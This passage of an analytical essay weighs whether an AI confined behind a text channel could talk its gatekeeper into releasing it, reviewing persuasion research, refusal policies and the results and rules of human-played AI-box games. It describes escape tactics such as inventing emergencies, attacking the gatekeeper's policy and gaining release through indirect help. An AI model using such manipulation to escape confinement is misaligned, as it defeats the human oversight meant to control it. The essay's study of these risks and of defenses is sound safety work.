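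Each face gave the participant at most one bit of information, and each choice gave the adversary at most one bit. Over 100 rounds, the length of the researchers' simulations, that is at most 100 bits in each direction, far less than a short chat contains. So a very narrow channel can still change what people do. But the participants had no reason to prefer either square and could learn which one was rewarded only from faces that the adversary controlled, so they were following the evidence sensibly. A gatekeeper has a strong reason to prefer one answer and knows things about the situation that the AI did not supply. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that a winning message exists for someone who has already decided.

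### Whether the sender can find it

Even if a message that would persuade the reader exists, the AI has to find it. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives three reasons why it might fail: brains may be chaotic, simulating them may take too much computation, and the AI can't see inside them.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly, which is why forecasters can't predict the weather a month ahead. If brains are chaotic, nobody could choose words that would make an arm move one inch at a given moment. But forecasters can still say that July will be warmer than January, and a persuader usually needs only that kind of prediction. The adversary in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues only had to make one choice more likely than the other, without being able to predict for certain what each person would do on each trial. Chaos is therefore a good argument against level 5 but a weaker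 one against the levels below.

The argument that simulating a brain takes too much computing power has a similar limit. The author points out that copying what a thing does is much easier than copying the thing exactly. An electric car carries passengers just as a petrol car does, but it sounds different. Reproducing a particular brain in full would therefore be practically impossible for an ordinary computer. But a persuader may need only a rough model that predicts which arguments someone will accept. For choices steered by rewards, the model can be very small. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, used networks with just four internal units in place of the larger, more opaque models that researchers had used to study such steering. The choice in that study was between two squares. Deciding whether to betray one's employer involves much more, and nobody knows how large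 a model of that decision would have to be.

The strongest of the three reasons is that the reader's mind is hidden. Someone who attacks a neural network can usually inspect its internal numbers or practise on a similar network. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* points out that attackers have no similar access to a brain. Suppose the AI knows the reader only from six typed replies of 20 words each. At 5.5 characters per word and about one bit per character, the replies contain about 660 bits. Placing the reader in one of a hundred profiles would take only seven bits, but most of the 660 concern the topic of conversation, and some of what the reader typed may be untrue.

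Whether a few replies are enough depends on how much the AI learns from each one. In the game of Twenty Questions, a good question eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, whatever the answer. With thirty such questions, an AI could find the one winning message among a billion. But if it learns from each reply only that the last message failed, it must try the messages one at a time. That takes about half a billion attempts on average, and a six-turn chat allows only six.

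Real conversations fall between these extremes. A reader who mentions having a sick parent tells the AI much more about which appeals might work than one who only ever types "no". The AI has also learned about people in general from their writing, just as the adversary learned from 484 strangers, and it may remember months of earlier conversations with the same reader. Being unable to see the reader's mind is therefore a much greater obstacle for a confined AI that talks to its gatekeeper for one evening than for an assistant that someone has confided in for a year.

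### What text removes and what it adds

People persuade each other with voices, faces, touch and gifts as well as text. *Levels of superpersuasion* treats much human persuasion as a form of exchange. A car salesman can offer a drive in an exciting car, an employer can offer money and status, and someone in a bar can offer romance. If most persuasion works like this, an AI that can only type is missing most of what it needs. It can promise a million pounds, but the reader has to believe that the money will come. The one thing it can give immediately is useful information.

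People may also find it easier to ignore the other party when they know it is a machine on a screen. Early cinema audiences reportedly crouched in their seats when a train came towards them on the screen. Later films looked far more realistic, but audiences didn't run for the exits because they knew they were in a cinema. A mother can persuade her child to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because she will be sad if none arrive, whereas a person who is tired of a chatbot can close the laptop.

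Communication research offers two conflicting theories about how much is lost when people communicate by text. Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed media richness theory in the 1980s to explain how managers choose between meetings, telephone calls and written messages. A rich medium allows quick feedback, carries several kinds of cue at once, permits natural language and lets people tailor what they say to one person. Face-to-face conversation is the richest and impersonal documents are among the poorest. Daft and Lengel argued that ambiguous matters need rich media, while routine ones can be put in writing. If persuading a reluctant person counts as an ambiguous matter, their theory implies that text is a poor way to do it.

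According to Joseph Walther's 1996 hyperpersonal model, text can sometimes create closer relationships than meeting in person. Writers can choose what to reveal about themselves and edit each message before sending it. Readers fill the gaps with guesses that are often too favourable. Each person then responds to this improved version of the other, and warmth builds on both sides. An AI seems well placed to benefit because it has no visible nervousness to hide and can present whatever personality the reader likes.

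Both theories have some support. Surveys in the 1980s found that managers tended to prefer richer media for more ambiguous messages. But when Alan Dennis and Susan Kinney tested the theory in 1998, by having people make decisions over video or text, matching the richness of the medium to the ambiguity of the task did not improve the decisions, although people with fewer cues took longer. In 2002 Lisa Tidwell and Walther compared strangers who got to know each other by computer with strangers who met in person. Those who typed relied more on direct, personal questions and on disclosures about themselves. Text may therefore help the AI's search even though it hides the reader's face, because it may encourage the reader to type what a persuader wants to know.

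These studies measured decisions and relationships, though, and persuasion may work differently. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues) tested persuasion directly. People were more willing to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do. The messages were one-way, like advertisements, so the study did not test what a face adds to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a recent experiment on video conversations in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make the speaker more persuasive. They warn that results from strangers may not apply to friends. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective, so a relationship may matter more than seeing a face.

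Text also changes the arguments people make. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but explored a wider range of ideas. Typing favoured concise, refined arguments. Such arguments suit a persuader with a strong case, but the study examined how the students thought and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

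Both sides also benefit from the time between messages. The AI can draft a thousand replies and send one. The reader can reread that reply, look up its claims or ask a friend about it, which is hard to do while someone is talking to them in person. How much this protects the reader depends on whether they use the time.

### What an experiment should show

Different versions of the objection predict different results. If the channel's capacity were the limit, an AI with a fifth as many words should have about a fifth of the effect. If persuasion depended only on knowing the right thing to say, an AI that knew it would do just as well with short messages as with long ones. If each extra argument added a little, cutting the words would weaken the AI's effect without eliminating it, which is what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened an AI's messages.

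The chess comparison predicts that more intelligence will eventually stop making an AI more persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving weak and strong models the same number of short replies and checking whether the strongest are still more persuasive than the rest. If the main obstacle is that the AI can't see what the reader is thinking, it should gain a lot from accurate information about the reader or from weeks of earlier conversation, and much less from longer messages. The same AI should do much better on a video call if the main obstacle is the lack of a voice and face.

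All of these experiments would need people who had already decided to refuse, because moving undecided readers by ten points is compatible with every level of the ladder from 2 upwards. The author's prediction that the ladder stops at 4a would fail only if an AI regularly got firmly opposed people to do things they would never normally do. If models came closer to this as they became more capable, while still using the same few hundred words, the comparison with a chess player who has lost half the pieces would look wrong.

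## Can a person simply refuse?

The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue objected that they could always say no, and never mentioned how narrow the channel was. If they are right, it doesn't matter how many messages the AI can send or how well it chooses them. Several people have defended versions of this view, for quite different reasons.

### Ten words

Caplan made his remark about ten words on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just agreed with him that intelligence allows only so much prediction and manipulation. Caplan then gave his example and his reason: "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed again and moved on to the worry that AIs might come to outnumber people.

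In *So Far*, a reply to Yudkowsky first posted in 2016, Caplan accepts that a hostile AI would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how fast AI will improve and, judging by the interview, about how persuasive words can be.

Ten words can have a large effect when they concern something the listener already cares about. "Your son is in hospital. Come to the entrance now" would make most parents stop what they were doing. It works because they want to protect the child and have some reason to believe the message. Ten words presumably couldn't turn any of Caplan's wishes towards suicide, so he is very probably right about himself. But he chose a very short message and an act he firmly opposes. A persuader might have far more time, or a listener who is much less opposed to the act.

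Caplan himself thinks persuasion gets harder to resist over time. Earlier in the same interview, while discussing the news, he said it is hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a very biased source for long without picking up its views. He thought knowing about the bias doesn't protect people much, because it takes so much effort to keep correcting for it.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a trial judge's conviction of Michelle Carter for involuntary manslaughter after her boyfriend died by suicide in 2014. She was 17 and he was 18. They had met in 2012, rarely saw each other, and kept up the relationship by text message and telephone. He was mentally ill and had attempted suicide before. Carter at first urged him to get professional help, but in the last weeks she pressed him to end his life.

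The judge found that Carter's conduct in the days before the death, including many text messages, was reckless but did not cause it. The judge found that she caused the death by telling the young man over the telephone on the last evening to go back, after he had changed his mind and moved to safety. Nobody recorded the call, so the finding rested on what she later wrote to a friend and on other evidence consistent with it. The higher court took the finding to include coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will".

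The case seriously challenges the claim that words never work that way. Carter was miles away and could only talk. But her listener was already suicidal and torn about it, she was his closest confidant, and the decisive words came by voice. The court also ruled on legal responsibility and did not measure how much her words contributed. The case therefore gives little reason to think that a stranger could do the same by text to someone in a stable state of mind. It suggests that the listener's state of mind and the length of the relationship matter much more than the number of words.

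### People are hard to fool

Caplan was speaking only for himself, but the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar case for people in general in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. In a talk of the same name at the University of New England, he gave examples of failure ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of many field experiments and found that, on average, campaign contact in American general elections changes almost nobody's choice of candidate.

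Mercier's explanation is that people have mental mechanisms of "open vigilance", which guard against harmful beliefs while leaving room for good evidence. The idea grew out of a 2010 paper on "epistemic vigilance" that he wrote with Dan Sperber and others, who argued that it would have made no evolutionary sense for humans to be gullible. According to leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, people instinctively test a statement by asking questions such as these:

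- Does it fit what I already believe?
- Does the speaker share my interests?
- Has the speaker shown competence in this area?
- Does the speaker have a reputation for being trustworthy?
- If the claim is complex, does the argument make sense?

Most of these questions concern things a listener can't observe directly. A listener has to infer good will from signs such as patience, concern and useful advice, which a persuader can produce without having any good will. An AI doesn't have to fake competence if most of its advice really is good. Its reputation comes from millions of ordinary conversations with other people, which reveal little about what it would do when the stakes are high.

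Shared interests are the hardest of these to fake in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the gatekeeper knows the AI is trying to get out. Vigilance should protect people much less if they think of a chatbot as a tool with no interests of its own, or don't know that a company has instructed it to promote something.

The evidence from mass persuasion also comes largely from one-way messages. A voter who thinks of an objection while reading a leaflet will probably throw the leaflet away, but an AI can answer that objection and the next one. This may partly explain why the chats that Hackenburg and colleagues studied changed opinions, while campaign contact mostly doesn't.

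Mercier acknowledges that people sometimes accept false confessions, spread wild rumours and fall for quack medicine, but he regards these failures as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That is a good answer to the claim that the public will believe anything. It is less reassuring when a persuader is looking for the bugs, because hackers still get into software that works well nearly all the time. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are discriminating listeners but finds it far less convincing that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

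One such rumour was that a pizzeria in Washington, DC, had a child sex ring in its basement. According to the same article about Mercier, millions of people spread it on social media, and one man went to the restaurant with an assault rifle. He shot open what he thought was the dungeon door and found a computer closet. The episode partly fits Mercier's view, because almost everyone who spread the rumour did nothing more about it, but the one man who acted on it put everyone in the restaurant in danger.

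People also resist persuasion for reasons unrelated to deception. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) lists three motives: concern about deception, reluctance to change, and dislike of having one's freedom threatened. An AI that proved its honesty would remove only the first, and a gatekeeper might still refuse because they hate being pushed. The paper also groups the ways people resist: avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way, or strengthening their confidence in their existing view. A gatekeeper who has agreed to spend two hours in a chat has given up most chances to avoid the message. They can still contest the AI's arguments, but the AI learns from each objection what they consider important.

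### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, doubts that a large advantage in intelligence brings much influence. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his website Idle Words, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski says that even if Hawking had spent his whole career studying cat behaviour, he still couldn't have talked the cat into it.

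Cegłowski expects readers to complain that he is cheating, since Hawking was disabled and couldn't pick the cat up. He replies that an AI on a server would have no body either and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. He adds that a vastly superior mind might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like a cat. Boing Boing repeated the example in June 2026 in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

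But talking to a cat fails because it doesn't understand sentences. In real life, Hawking would have asked somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and they would have done it. An AI with a human gatekeeper is in the same position as Hawking with an assistant, because the listener understands the request and can physically carry it out. Cegłowski's other animal example, the Australian army's failed campaign against emus in the 1930s, has the same weakness, because the soldiers couldn't negotiate with the emus.

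Cegłowski's doubt that a very different mind could understand people is more serious, and it was reasonable in 2016. But language models learn from human writing, and their success against champion debaters would be hard to explain if they had no useful model of human listeners. He could still be right about a future AI that learned in another way.

Cegłowski's own talk also gives an example of how persuasive words can be. In his twenties, he often drove home at night through Vermont's forests while listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". The people on the radio weren't superhumanly intelligent, and they weren't talking to him in particular.

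Unlike Cegłowski, the cat can't be persuaded by any argument. A gatekeeper might get the same protection by deciding beforehand not to act on anything the AI says.

### Always answering no

If the gatekeeper's policy is to refuse whatever the AI says, no message will work. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, wrote that people can decide to be "nearly infinitely suspicious" of any AI that argues for its own release. To succeed, an argument would have to be simple enough for the gatekeeper to follow but clever enough to overcome suspicions adopted to guard against such arguments.

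Cegłowski defends rejecting an argument even when one can't answer it. He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. He calls judging the case on its merits the "inside view". Someone taking the "outside view" would notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. He also cites Alexander, who as a young man found each crackpot history convincing, and then each rebuttal. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that his feeling of being convinced was a poor guide to the truth.

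Probability theory supports this caution when the speaker is very persuasive. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing the AI is safe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The AI then makes a convincing case for release. The gatekeeper should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a convincing case if release is safe ÷ chance if it is unsafe)

An ordinary speaker might always make a convincing case for release when it is safe, but only one time in ten when it isn't. Being convinced then raises the probability that release is safe from 10 to 53 per cent (odds of 1/9 × 1/0.1, or about 1.1). A brilliant persuader might succeed nine times in ten even when release is unsafe, so the probability rises only from 10 to 11 per cent (odds of 1/9 × 1/0.9, or about 0.12). The more persuasive the AI is, the less a gatekeeper should conclude from being persuaded. This doesn't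 apply to arguments that people can check without trusting the AI, such as a mathematical proof that a separate program verifies.

Still, a gatekeeper who accepts all of this may abandon it later, because they continue to read the messages and the AI can attack the policy itself. It might claim that whoever wrote the policy never foresaw the present emergency. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers had also meant to refuse, and both let him out.

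The policy must also cover the requests the AI actually makes. A gatekeeper who has sworn never to open the door could still run a short program, forward a note to a colleague or build a machine to the AI's design without breaking that promise. Vinge's prisoner escaped through helpful advice of this kind. A gatekeeper could prevent this by never doing anything the AI suggests, but would then have little reason to keep it running.

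Refusing every request means losing the benefit of the genuine ones. For example, an office might receive 100 requests, of which 95 are genuine and 5 are fraudulent. If granting a genuine request is worth £1,000 and granting a fraudulent one costs £10,000, an office that grants everything gains £95,000 and loses £50,000, which leaves it £45,000 better off than if it had refused everything. If each fraud costs £100,000 instead, granting everything leaves it £405,000 worse off. The gatekeeper of a dangerous AI is in the second situation, and the possible loss may be far greater. Most people who use an AI at work are closer to the first, and they couldn't do their jobs if they rejected all its advice.

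An easier policy is to sleep on every important request and consult other people before agreeing. This gives the gatekeeper time to check facts and brings in people who haven't just spent hours talking to the AI. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one person, and three people must agree independently, its chance of fooling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Real colleagues are seldom that independent. An argument that exploits a common mistake may fool all three, especially if they hear it from a gatekeeper who already believes it. They would do better to divide the work, so that one checks the facts while another ignores the argument and considers only the requested action. Delay is harmful in a real emergency, and an AI that knows about the policy has a reason to invent an emergency.

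### Prisoners and guards

Prisons seem to show that people can resist persuasion in practice. Many prisoners badly want to leave and can talk to their guards for years, yet they rarely talk their way out. Prison security is far from perfect, so if persuasion worked well on guards, such escapes would presumably be more common.

However, much of this security comes from the way prisons divide authority. A guard usually can't release someone without colleagues noticing, and would risk going to prison for it. Most prisoners know this and probably never ask. Prisoners often do argue for their release to official bodies that can grant it, such as parole boards, and sometimes succeed. They can also persuade staff to do smaller favours that help them escape. Two men who broke out of a New York State prison in 2015 had persuaded a civilian employee to bring them tools.

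The prison comparison therefore supports splitting the power to release an AI among several people who watch each other. It gives less support to relying on one gatekeeper's willpower, as in Yudkowsky's game. Guards and prisoners are also about equally intelligent, so we can't learn from prisons what would happen if one side were far more capable. But prisons hold many experienced con artists, and most of them seem to serve their sentences, which is some evidence that a good institution can withstand above-average skill at persuasion.

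### Feeling immune to persuasion

People who say they would simply refuse are predicting their own behaviour, and their confidence may make them easier to persuade. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) tested this in three studies of resistance to deceptive advertising. Participants read a brief training text on how to tell legitimate appeals to authority from illegitimate ones, such as an advertisement that presents someone as an expert on a subject they know nothing about.

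In the first study, the training made advertisements with illegitimate appeals less persuasive and those with legitimate appeals more persuasive. The second study found that the resistance extended to new examples, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory. In the third, resistance was greatest when the researchers also showed participants that they were personally vulnerable to this kind of deception.

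Someone who thinks they can "always just say no" has much the same attitude that the training in the third study was meant to remove. A gatekeeper who starts by thinking "this could work on me" is probably better prepared. The training also avoids the main drawback of refusing everything, because participants became more willing to listen to fair appeals.

But unlike an advertisement, an AI can adapt when a reader sees through it. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that resistance depends on people recognising both their own vulnerability and the other party's intention to manipulate them unduly. Training can teach people about their vulnerability in advance, but they have to detect the intention during the conversation, while the AI tries to hide it. Trained readers might even be easier to persuade than untrained ones if the AI passed as a legitimate authority.

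## Role-played tests: the AI-box games

In Yudkowsky's game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, whose confidence is being tested. The game can show whether someone who has resolved to refuse, and knows exactly what the other player wants, keeps refusing for an evening. It can't measure what a superintelligence could do, because the AI player is human.

### What each rule is for

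The rules heavily favour the gatekeeper, who can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate but can use only text. Yudkowsky didn't intend the contest to be fair. The players are trying to settle a disputed question, and finding that one of them has no chance of winning would also answer it.

The AI player can't use real-world incentives. They can promise the gatekeeper's character eternal life, but they can't offer the person playing the gatekeeper $100 or threaten them. Otherwise, a win might show only that bribes and threats work. The one exception is the handicap, a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out, which gives the gatekeeper a small reason to resist.

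The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. It doesn't count if the AI player tricks them into typing "you are out" in answer to some other question. An indirect escape doesn't count either, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. A real AI could take either route, so in this respect the game is harder for the AI player than a real escape would be.

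Other rules stop the gatekeeper from winning by not taking part. The gatekeeper must keep talking for a minimum time, normally two hours, and the AI player can't lose before then. After that, the conversation can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing. The gatekeeper also can't stall by demanding something that no player could supply. If they demand a cure for cancer, the AI player can say they have provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If they want a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.

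This keeps the game moving but removes the protection of a real delay, because the imaginary week lasts a second and changes nothing.

*About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out a possible loophole. An AI player who can declare that they have supplied a cure for cancer could also declare that they have supplied a text that compels the gatekeeper to open the box. One reader proposed a more precise rule, under which the AI player can produce only what both players agree a real AI could produce. A gatekeeper who doubts that such a text is possible could then reject it.

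When Michael Wiik asked what would happen if the AI player lied about following the rules, Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone has broken them. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends a message announcing the release. These rules protect the gatekeeper from a cheating opponent, but the two players could still mislead the public by agreeing to report a false result.

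The best-known changes to the rules come from a LessWrong user called Tuxedage. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage objected that the original rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage banned both because they broke the players' immersion in the story and went against the spirit of the experiment. The new rules make the game a better test of whether words can persuade someone who reads them, but not of whether a gatekeeper can stay safe by not reading.

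### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He won his first two games, in 2002, and the second lasted about four hours because the gatekeeper kept listening. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like "the person I turned into when I started to lose", as quoted in the sceptical wiki article *AI-box experiment*.

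Justin Corwin played far more games than anyone else. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, he played 26, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. The wiki reports that he and Yudkowsky were both released in many but not all of their games, but doesn't give Corwin's score.

Two later players wrote detailed accounts. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes winning as the AI against a regular role-playing partner called Tarwedge. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who goes by datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra.

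| AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes and length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell, March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean, July 2002 | $20; about 4 hours | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three later gatekeepers | Up to $5,000 | One released, two refused |
| Justin Corwin | 26 people | No time limit | Many released, some refused |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic, 2013 | Not stated | Released |
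| Tuxedage | Alexei, September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won; 2½ hours | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous, September 2013 | The same; 5 hours | Refused |
| Tuxedage | Three others, 2013 | Not stated | Two released, one refused |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage, 2013 | Not stated | Refused |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge, 2015 | No money; just over 2½ hours | Released |
| Ra | datawitch, reported by 2024 | No money; about 4 hours | Released |

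Tuxedage announced two wins in one post, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage later gave a record of three wins and three losses, which matches the reported games only without the win as gatekeeper. The table lists 14 games besides Corwin's, and the gatekeeper released the AI in 8 of those 14.

pinkgothic's win is also less clear than it looks. Before the game, pinkgothic told Tarwedge that the AI would lose if he had not released it by 19:18, two and a half hours later. Tarwedge gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, then remarked that he hadn't thought to check the clock. Yudkowsky's rules let a game run on while the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the result can stand. By the deadline that pinkgothic had announced, however, Tarwedge had already won.

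The sceptical wiki article criticises Yudkowsky's own web page for still listing only two wins. The criticism is fair, but he reported the losses elsewhere. Five games are too few to show how good he was, because three wins in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

### Why the conversations are secret

The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more. When a reader of the mailing list asked to see the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want people to read a transcript and say that it wouldn't have convinced them. He argued that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a joke about the password that gives full control of a computer.

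His main argument has some force. A persuader chooses arguments to suit the listener, so readers who are unmoved by an argument made to someone else learn little about how they would respond to one made for them. But secrecy prevents readers from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in too easily, or whether the AI player won in a way that no real AI could copy.

datawitch kept the rule for a different reason. The conversation contained things that neither friends nor strangers were meant to read, and datawitch thought it would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A reader agreed, and pointed out that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a huge incentive not to become known as the sucker who opened the box.

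pinkgothic published the log with Tarwedge's consent, which gave Yudkowsky's prediction a small test. One reader responded much as he had expected, by writing that they would never do what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about a dangerous AI. Yet the same reader thought the log showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another still didn't believe the result but accepted that this game, unlike the secret ones, seemed to be real. For both of these readers, the transcript seems to have done Yudkowsky's case more good than harm.

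### How determined the gatekeepers were

Finney proposed questioning gatekeepers in public before a game, and he wanted outsiders to suggest reasons for keeping the AI in the box. He thought a published transcript of the questioning would make any later change of mind more impressive.

The proposal fits the secrecy rule because it leaves the game itself private. It would also make the gatekeeper harder to beat, since they would begin with more reasons to refuse and would have stated their position publicly.

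Later players took the less demanding approach of asking gatekeepers, before and after a game, to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Tuxedage did this, and pinkgothic used the same questions. One question was about an "Oracle AI", a real AI that people keep confined and use only to answer questions.

| Gatekeeper | Chance that the human AI player would win | Chance that an Oracle AI would beat them, before the game | The same, after the game | Outcome |
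|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 2% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Refused |
| Anonymous | Under 1% | 50% | Over 80% | Refused |
| Tarwedge | 0% | 25% | 90% | Released |

Alexei was almost certain that a real AI would beat him, so he didn't hold the view the game was meant to refute. datawitch also expected to lose to a superintelligence and was confident only of beating another human. Only Tarwedge comes close to the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and even he allowed a one-in-four chance. Tuxedage admitted playing people who already believed they could lose to a real AI, and wasn't sure the games had changed anything.

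The AI players were overconfident too. Tuxedage gave himself or herself a 90 per cent chance against Alexei and 85 per cent against the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost both games. If those estimates had been right, two losses would have been very unlikely:

chance of losing both = 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent

Tuxedage made the first estimate before agreeing to change the rules for Alexei, who worried that the AI player could win too easily by inventing facts about the imaginary world. In their game, the gatekeeper decided those facts. Alexei later thought he would have lost under the original rules.

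Nearly all the gatekeepers volunteered because the idea interested them. Corwin's subjects are a partial exception, because he approached them. Tuxedage played the highest bidders, and someone who pays $300 for a game may want it to be memorable. Both gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage that September praised the experience and said it had been worth the money. Tuxedage wondered whether their praise reflected skill or "post-purchase rationalization", the tendency to convince oneself that a purchase was worthwhile.

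The money was also a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Tuxedage's gatekeepers owed $300 whatever happened, so opening the box cost them only another $450. The winnings were to go to Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and people who enjoy this game may be happy to support the institute.

Yudkowsky won both games with $10 or $20 at stake but only one of the three with large sums at stake, which might mean that gatekeepers hold out when they have something to lose. But suppose that the stakes made no difference, and that two of the five games were going to be losses. The chance that both would fall among the last three is:

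3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10

A pattern that arises by luck three times in ten is weak evidence, but the one gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game believed the pattern was real. He had tried to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to win.

It isn't clear what the right stakes would be. A real gatekeeper could lose far more than $5,000, so a game played for nothing makes persuasion look too easy. But a real gatekeeper might also gain a great deal by releasing a safe AI. A cash bet makes persuasion look too hard, because it gives the player a reason to refuse even when they conclude that their character should open the box.

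### Whether to believe the reports

*About the AI-Box experiment* argues that a win shows only that Yudkowsky could get someone to post a message saying they had let him out, and that he could have done so by threatening them in real life, which a boxed AI could not do. Readers replied that the rules forbid this, and one quoted Yudkowsky's assurance that he "didn't bribe the other player, or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment". The critic answered that nobody could be convinced of what had happened without seeing the conversation. Another reader pointed out that even a published log could be fake.

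Some posters in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment* were also doubtful. One, writing as a scientist, asked why anyone should believe the games had taken place. Arenamontanus, a member who knew some of the players, considered them very sincere and found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky would make up the results. But he agreed that someone should run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and ideally publish it in a peer-reviewed paper.

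Mixed motives are more of a worry than outright fraud. Many people who play this game think AI is dangerous, and a story about a gatekeeper who gave in helps to convince others. A gatekeeper might therefore report a release for the publicity, without having changed their mind about the imaginary AI. In *Here’s my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, LessWrong users argue about whether an AI player could openly appeal to this motive. One thought it would probably be enough to win, while another objected that it would break the ban on real-world considerations. If any gatekeeper did give in for this reason, we learn nothing about confinement from the result, because a real AI's escape would not be a warning staged to help others.

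A few outsiders have read the secret logs. One LessWrong user confirmed that Tuxedage and SoundLogic had followed the rules, and Alexei confirmed the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's game. This makes fabrication much less likely, although Alexei was not a neutral reader because he had just played Tuxedage himself. pinkgothic's log has a gap because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game, and the two players reconstructed the missing part from memory.

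Selective reporting is harder to rule out. A gatekeeper who just refuses for two hours has little to write about. In the comments on datawitch's post, one person who had won as gatekeeper suspected that others don't bother to report wins they expected, and another mentioned an easy win from about 2015. If gatekeepers had also won another 50 games that nobody reported, the AI's success rate would fall from 8 in 14 (57 per cent) to 8 in 64 (12.5 per cent).

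We therefore can't use the published results to estimate how often a human AI player wins. But even a very biased record could show that persuasion sometimes works, because unreported games don't undo a genuine release.

### A human persuader with two hours

The case for taking the games seriously is that the AI player is handicapped: they are only human, they usually have a single evening, and their opponent is free to be unreasonable. Even the sceptical wiki article says that winning consistently under these conditions would strongly support Yudkowsky's claim. He won three of his five games, which isn't consistent success, but if his opponents had been right, he would have won none.

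The human players were also slow. In the game against Alexei, the two players together wrote about 13,000 words in 150 minutes, or 87 words per minute. In the five-hour game, the two players together wrote about 57 words per minute. An average adult can read 238 words per minute, so an AI that replied instantly could have shown the gatekeeper several times as many words.

datawitch raises the matter of time. After four hours with Ra, datawitch was exhausted, and imagined having to do the same in an eight-hour shift every day against something faster and better informed. On the other hand, Ra had the advantage of living with datawitch, and Tuxedage already knew Alexei. An AI that has never met its gatekeeper would have to learn about them through the chat.

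Gatekeepers who held out apparently differed widely in how close they came to giving in. Russell Wallace, one of the two who beat Yudkowsky, took the question of release seriously but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". Alexei came close to yielding a couple of times. The anonymous gatekeeper believed he had escaped only just in time, helped by what Tuxedage had published about earlier games. The games used human persuaders, so they don't show whether a more capable one would have persuaded someone like Wallace.

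SoundLogic, who did release Tuxedage, later stopped agreeing with the decision. SoundLogic described the earlier agreement as a phase that lasted quite a while, not a momentary lapse. Researchers measuring opinions would record this as an effect that faded. But a real gatekeeper who is persuaded for ten minutes has long enough to open the door, and regretting it the next day doesn't undo the release.

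The games undermine the argument from imagination more than the practice of confinement. Alexei was sure he would win because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him. After nearly losing, he called this "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded". He is right if several of the reported releases are genuine.

### What a better experiment would need

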